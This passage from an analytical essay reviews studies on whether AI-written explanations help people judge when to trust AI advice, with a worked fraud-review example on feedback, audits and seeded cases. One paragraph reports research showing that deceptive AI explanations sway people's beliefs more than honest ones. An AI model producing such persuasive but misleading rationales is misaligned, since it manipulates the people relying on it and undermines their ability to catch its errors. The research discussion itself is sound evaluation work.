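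Khanna and colleagues also propose a model of why this happens. In their model, a rationale multiplies the reader's odds that the AI's answer is right by exp(*λq*), where *q* is how good the rationale seems and *λ* is how easily rationales sway the reader. They assume that a language model's rationales seem equally good whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose that before seeing the advice, a student gives the recommended drug a 30% chance of being right, and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the advice should raise the student's estimate to about 82%. A rationale that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the estimate to 87%, whether or not the drug is right.

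The researchers inferred how accurate each student thought the AI was from how much the student's answer changed. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above its actual accuracy. Students who saw no explanations treated it as 83.9% accurate, so explanations account for only about 4 of the 15 points, although the paper's abstract can give the impression that they account for all of them.

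The experiment also varied whether the AI named one drug or gave probabilities for two, for example 70% for one and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points with a single drug. This 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance, and it is too weak to support Khanna and colleagues' conclusion that expressing uncertainty backfires when an explanation comes with it. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation still gave the right drug more points (11.6%) than students who saw a single drug without an explanation (10.4%). The explanation seems to have removed some of the protection that probabilities gave, but there is no sign that students would have done better without the probabilities.

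The net-gain formula is also useful for checking a paper's figures. An undated draft of *AI Transparency Paradox*, the study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points, a loss of 4.6 and a net gain of 3.2. At an accuracy of 73.4%, the formula gives a net gain of only 1.9 from that gain and loss. The figures in the 2025 version are consistent with the formula.

In a smaller trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 novice medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Students who saw misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If *g* were zero, an explanation would do net harm at any accuracy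 below 100%. But a trial of this size could easily miss a gain of a few points, and even a small gain matters when the AI is usually right.

### More persuasive and less honest rationales

If rationales mainly persuade people, more forceful ones might increase reliance further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants predicted either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. After each case they learned whether they had been right.

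Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral rationale than with the prediction alone, and the mildly persuasive rationale had a similar but weaker effect. The extremely persuasive rationale had no clear effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

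These results are what one would expect from reassurance. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 points more often on right and wrong answers alike, accuracy rises by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. People's behaviour can therefore change even when an experiment finds no effect on accuracy. The experiment also suggests that asking a language model for plain, neutral reasons is a weak safeguard, because the neutral version increased reliance the most.

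All of those rationales at least argued for what the model had predicted. The title of Danry and colleagues' (2025) paper states its main result, that deceptive explanations lead people to change their beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. Marusich and colleagues add that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than no explanation. Deceptive explanations may persuade more than honest ones because their writer can choose whatever sounds most convincing instead of having to work with the facts of the case. An organisation that buys an AI system from someone with an interest in its decisions therefore has reason to measure *l* on planted errors that come with the best arguments the system can produce, because errors found in old cases may come with weaker arguments.

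### Decisions without a known right answer

Some organisations cannot tell which of an AI's answers are right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions, at MIT Solve, an MIT programme that runs competitions for innovations with a social purpose. Adding written rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations to reject.

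Nobody can look up whether a rejected idea would have succeeded, but an organisation can always separate the results by what the AI recommended. This is informative when wrongly accepting an idea has different consequences from wrongly rejecting one. In a competition, evaluators can drop a wrongly accepted weak entry in a later round, but a wrongly rejected strong entry usually gets no second look. A rationale that makes rejection easier therefore increases the mistakes that the organisation is least likely to discover.

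The bank has a similar problem with blocked payments. It could let through a small random share of the payments that reviewers want to block, up to a limit on the amount, and see which turn out to be fraudulent. The bank would lose some money to fraud, but it could estimate how often rationales persuade reviewers to block honest customers.

### Trials in which explanations helped

The strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from a radiology trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a short answer of about 60 words, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of a single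 diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer.

| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
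| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Compared with the short answer, the step-by-step explanation made radiologists somewhat more likely to follow correct diagnoses and about equally likely to follow wrong ones, as one would expect if the explanation were informative. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But the table shows that radiologists caught errors about as often with the short answer, and clearly less often only with the list of five diagnoses. If they had been checking the reasoning, they should also have hesitated when it was wrong, but they followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the explanation contained errors (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%).

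The groups also received advice of different quality. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate, so that group saw 16 right answers out of 20, compared with 15 for the short answer and 13 for the list. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step explanation, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. Since the list did best on those cases, it probably did worst in the full results largely because its advice was worse.

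Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference. They also analyzed all cases, adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step format still performed better (*p* = 0.016), so a modest benefit is plausible. The trial shows more clearly that a prompt which improves the AI's answers also improves the decisions of people who use them. That is valuable to a hospital, but the improvement comes from the better answers rather than the explanations.

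Other medical studies are favourable too. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report that explanations resembling a dermatologist's improved accuracy. A related study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that gives reasons in words and marks regions of the image. Dermatologists had more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the system than with conventional AI. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a positive effect on decision-making in 23 of 34 studies and a negative effect in only one. But an explanation can count as positive even if it only makes people agree more with a good AI. Of the six studies that looked at safety, only two found a positive effect.

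### What separates the helpful explanations

Some good average results can come simply from people agreeing more often with an AI that is better at the task than they are. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, and the AI also did better than the lay people who judged moles and the students who chose drugs.

An explanation informs people only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays with help from an AI whose answers and explanations were sometimes wrong. Explanations improved performance when they were correct for right answers and faulty for wrong ones. Faulty explanations of right answers made people do worse, and correct explanations of wrong answers misled them into accepting those answers.

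That finding implies that improving the explanations of an AI's wrong answers, for example by making every sentence true and well written, can make an explanation system more dangerous. The misleading rationale about the asymmetrical mole consisted of true, well-written sentences. A designer who wants explanations to inform people should compare a sample of explanations for right answers with a sample for wrong ones. If an experienced analyst who does not know the outcomes cannot tell the two samples apart, the explanations give analysts no basis for telling right answers from wrong ones.

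The analyst must also recognise the difference and act on it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations showed that the AI was looking at irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy. This sign of the error was evidently not obvious enough. When an explanation highlights a region of an image, the clinician must still work out that the region is irrelevant and what the right diagnosis is.

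### Which accuracy to put into the formula

The value of *p* has to come from the cases that analysts will see, which may be much harder than the model's average case. Suppose a fraud model is correct on 95% of all payments but only 60% of those it sends to reviewers, because it handles the easy ones automatically. Using the gain and loss from the mole trial, a bank that set *p* at 95% would expect the rationale to add about 4.2 points, but its reviewers would gain only about 0.3.

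Trials often include a larger share of AI errors than occurs in practice, because researchers need enough wrong answers to study. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists judged images of lung nodules with a model that was right on half of the test cases, which did not reflect its real performance. The explanations helped them when the model was right but could persuade them to accept its mistakes when it was wrong. Averaging over these cases would understate how much the explanations help in practice. Reporting *g* and *l* separately lets readers calculate the benefit at the model accuracy in their own work.

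The bank can do the same calculation for each type of case. Suppose the model is right about 90% of the payments it flags because of a new phone, but only 50% of those it flags because of an unusual shop. With the figures from the mole trial, rationales would add about 3.7 points on the first type and subtract about 0.9 on the second, so the bank could show them only for the first. Khanna and colleagues simulated a similar rule, under which users saw explanations only when the AI's confidence was in its top 15%, and estimated that this rule would achieve 70% of the greatest possible benefit.

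Reviewers would soon notice that flags without a rationale are less reliable. They could then use the presence of a rationale to judge a flag, even if the rationale's wording was uninformative. The bank could give them the same information from the first day by stating next to each flag how often the model has been right about payments of that type.

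## Giving analysts feedback, and what the pooled evidence shows

A bank must find out which flags were correct before it can state how often its model has been right about each type of payment. To learn when to follow the model, reviewers also need to know which of their own decisions were correct. Most experiments never tell participants this, which may be one reason explanations have so little effect in these studies.

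### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

To measure synergy, they compared the human and AI together with whichever of the two did better alone. The experiments used different units, such as accuracy or error, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

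*g* ≈ (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also includes a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. Suppose a fraud model alone classifies 85% of payments correctly, reviewers who use it average 83%, and the standard deviation is 8 points. Then *g* is −2/8, or −0.25. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the same loss of accuracy would give −0.5, so *g* is not a difference in percentage points.

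On average, people working with an AI scored lower than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* for synergy = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people working with an AI would score below the average of the better one alone. People with an AI did much better than people without one (*g* = 0.64), and about 74% of them would beat the average person working alone. The AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to use the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

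Explanations made no significant difference. The average effect was −0.25 for the 142 results with explanations and −0.21 for the 228 without. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which researchers used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, and with the AI they reached 69%, which is still below the AI. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the reason may simply be that overruling an AI lowers accuracy more when the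 AI is much better than the person.

The finding on explanations averages results from very different experiments. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, so some explanations may have helped while others did harm. The experiments being compared also differ in many ways besides their use of explanations, so the comparison is weaker evidence about an explanation's behavioural value than a trial that randomly assigns people to see one or not.

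People chose among options or gave a number in 336 of the 370 results. Deep learning models provided the AI's answers in 198 results, researchers simulated the AI in 65, and the rest used simpler models. The search ended only seven months after ChatGPT's release, so the meta-analysis offers little evidence on written rationales from language models. Most trials of such rationales, including the one by Marusich and colleagues, came later.

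### Explanations with and without feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see what participants had a chance to learn. None of the 370 results came from routine work, and 332 came from a single session. The typical experiment had 30 cases and no practice. Participants got outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after they decided, in only ten of the papers.

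The researchers then estimated synergy separately for results with and without feedback. The table shows the estimates of *g* with 95% intervals.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 results | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 results |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 results | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 results |

In the top row, when people saw explanations but never learned whether they had been right, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. The difference between the two cells is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people find out how reliable the AI is.

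That is plausible, but this comparison cannot show that feedback caused the difference, because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from at most five papers. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as the participants on the reviews, which makes synergy easier to achieve because each can correct the other. That study showed synergy with explanations and feedback, but the explanations added almost nothing to it.

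Berger and colleagues checked for such problems by adding the other characteristics from the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time. The direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 versions. This is reassuring, but five papers are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other features that distinguish those papers. The number of results involving explanations also differs between the two analyses (142 in the original and 172 in the reanalysis), so I would not rely on the exact figures.

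A bank that already gives feedback and is deciding whether to add an explanation would compare the two cells in the right-hand column. Their estimates are 0.30 and −0.02, and the intervals overlap widely.

### An experiment that varied both

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues did randomise feedback in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), but the final version came out in 2024, too late for the meta-analysis. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They judged ten couples unaided, then saw an AI's estimate for each and could revise their own. The AI's underlying model was right about 79% of the time.

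Some participants also saw a bar chart of what mattered to the AI, either in general or for that couple. Half of the conditions revealed the real outcome after each revised estimate. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who changes their estimate from 40% to 60% after the AI gives 80% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 means adopting the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means moving away from it.

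Feedback raised this weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, but it significantly reduced people's errors only in the first, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Neither chart reliably increased reliance or improved accuracy, and there was no sign that feedback made the charts more useful. This goes against the pattern in the reanalysis, though ten couples may be too few for anyone to learn how to use a chart. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, rationales increased reliance, largely on wrong predictions, even though people received feedback after each case.

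Ahn and colleagues also looked at why feedback raised reliance more than accuracy. With feedback, the share of estimates that went beyond the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from the AI's estimate rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. When following the AI had made people's estimates worse, they trusted it much less on the next couples and often went against it.

Reacting so strongly to one outcome is a mistake. Among couples to whom a perfectly calibrated AI gives a 70% chance of a second date, about three in ten will still not want one. A fraud reviewer who blocks a payment on the model's advice and then hears from an angry customer has learned very little about whether the next flag will be right. Totals of the model's right and wrong flags over many payments would be a better guide, although this experiment did not test such totals.

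### Telling analysts where the model is weak

Feedback lets people discover where a model is less accurate, but the bank could also just tell them. Suppose the model flags 80 payments for new phones, where it is right 90% of the time as before, and 20 for unusual shops, where it is right half the time. A reviewer who hears only that the model is right 82% of the time has no reason to treat the two types differently. Reviewers who know both rates could follow the model on phones and use their own judgement on shops. If they would judge 70% of the shop payments correctly on their own, they would make 72 + 14 = 86 correct decisions instead of 82.

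Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2025 paper that Berger and colleagues cite, Rieger and colleagues found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task, where people must keep adjusting to a changing situation. Reviewing separate payments is different work, so the result may not apply to it.

Information about overall performance seems less promising. In the diabetes study by Chen and colleagues, the chart of past performance did not significantly change how well people's reliance on the AI matched its correctness. If anything, the match got slightly worse, but the group was small.

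The bank can find the weak spots by training a small decision tree on the model's past mistakes to predict when the model will be wrong. The tree's branches give rules short enough to read, such as "unusual shop, account less than a year old". The bank should check each rule on payments it did not use to build the tree, because some apparent weak spots will be due to chance.

### What people keep when the AI is gone

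*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) distinguishes learning *from* an AI, which improves people's own decisions, from learning *about* it, which helps them decide how much weight to give its advice. In the paper's laboratory experiment, 288 people predicted house prices. Transparent models, whose decision rules people could see, helped participants make better predictions later without the AI, especially if the rules were simple. Black-box models and more complex transparent ones instead made people less likely to wrongly discount the AI's advice.

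Weaker participants did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, while stronger participants did best with a black box. Jiang and colleagues think the stronger participants had less to learn about prices and were more inclined to dismiss good advice. A bank might therefore start its own trial by showing trainees a simple account of the model's rules and giving experienced reviewers little more than the answer.

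Conversation with an AI seems to teach less than people think. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fabricated, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. During the discussion, the chatbot gave evidence and tried to persuade anyone who was wrong.

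The dialogues raised accuracy on the discussed items by 21 points on average. But the skill did not transfer:

| | Change in accuracy from the first session to the last |
|---|---|
| Alone, before talking to the AI | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |
| Alone, on new items after talking to the AI | −15.3 points |

The larger fall came almost entirely from fabricated news, which people increasingly took for real. The experiment gives no sign that a month of dialogues made anyone better at spotting fakes, but it is much weaker evidence that the dialogues made people worse at it. The fall before talking to the AI was not statistically significant, so people may have recovered between sessions. No group did the same task without AI, so tiredness, boredom or harder items in the last session could also account for some of the decline.

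Even the 21-point gain overstates the AI's benefit, because Rani and colleagues had removed the six items out of 55 that it got wrong. Participants who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, so a chatbot that made mistakes would also have persuaded some people of wrong answers.

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics and came to believe that the AI was teaching them, but the group as a whole had not improved. One of these sceptics complained in the first session that the AI had cited no sources, and by the last session credited it with teaching them to cross-check sources.

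The style of the conversation may matter. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the dialogue (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new ones afterwards (0.29). Rani and colleagues examined up to 21 such strategies, so a few correlations of this size could arise by chance. Guiding questions are still worth testing on trainees, because an assistant that makes trainees find the log entry themselves gives them practice for working without it.

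### Feedback when outcomes arrive late or never

Participants in these experiments could learn the right answer within seconds. A fraud reviewer might hear about an approved fraud six weeks later, when the customer disputes the charge, and may never hear about an honest payment they blocked. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback. Feedback in fraud review is also one-sided. A reviewer who hears mainly about missed frauds will tend to block more and more payments, because they don't see the harm done by blocking honest ones.

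A bank can put together better feedback, but most of the pieces are untested in this setting:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Give the right answer soon after the decision | Tested in two randomised experiments: reliance rose in both, accuracy clearly in one |
| Describe the types of case the model gets wrong | Tested in a control task, inference for reviewing cases |
| Get right answers by auditing a random sample | Inference |
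| Mix in seeded cases with known answers | Inference |
| Send each analyst a summary of errors by type of case | Inference |
| Have analysts judge some cases without the AI | Researchers have used it to measure skill; that it preserves skill is inference |
| Measure again after each model update | Inference |

For the audit, senior reviewers take a random sample of decided payments and investigate each one thoroughly, for example by calling the customer. They should not see the model's answer or its explanation, or they may repeat its mistakes. The sample should include payments on which the original reviewer and the model agreed, because both can be wrong. Suppose reviewers handle 3,000 payments in a month and disagree with the model on 300. If an audit of 100 disagreements finds that the reviewer was wrong on 40, and an audit of 100 agreements finds that both were wrong on 8, there are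 about 120 errors among the 300 disagreements and 216 among the 2,700 agreements. Auditing only the disagreements would miss almost two-thirds of the errors, including every case in which a reviewer accepted the model's mistake because of its explanation.

Seeded cases are old payments with known outcomes that the bank disguises as new ones and adds to the queue. The reviewer gets the right answer immediately after deciding, so they provide quick feedback that live payments cannot. Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded cases, but not which ones they are.

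Some of the seeded cases should be ones that people find easy but the model gets wrong. A bank that seeds only difficult payments would never notice when the model's errors mislead analysts on easy ones. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses judged which patients were emergencies. Misleading AI predictions led them to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, on routine cases they handled easily on their own. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

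With two seeded payments a day, each reviewer sees about 40 a month. If the model is wrong on half of them, that gives 20 chances to see whether the reviewer catches its mistakes. This is too few to judge one person, because a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes on average would often score between 30% and 70% in a single month. Pooling three reviewers over three months gives 180 chances and a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Reviewers also need to hear that the seeded cases contain more model errors than the live queue does, or they will learn from the feedback to distrust the model too much.

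The monthly summary combines both sources. An entry might read, "On flags for unusual shops, the model was right 19 times out of 40. You followed it 36 times." A reviewer can act on these totals in a way they can't act on one disputed charge. The bank should leave out flag types with only a few cases, since their figures would vary as much as single outcomes do.

The bank can keep a small randomised comparison running to test whether the explanation itself is still worth having, which none of this shows. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends experiments that compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their systems work. The bank could add a group that sees the model's answer without the explanation. It could also vary who gets the monthly summary, which would provide the evidence on feedback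 that the meta-analysis lacks.

After a model update, what reviewers have learned about the model may no longer hold. Suppose an update raises the model's overall accuracy from 80% to 84% but lowers its accuracy on gift-card purchases from 90% to 70%. Reviewers who have learned to follow it on 95% of gift-card flags, right or wrong, would now accept about 28 mistakes in every 100 such flags instead of 9 or 10. The bank can catch much of this decline before release by running the new model on its audited and seeded payments and listing the payment types on which accuracy fell. It should then tell reviewers about those types, withdraw the old summaries and seed extra gift-card payments for the first few weeks, because a warning may not be enough to change a habit that used to work.
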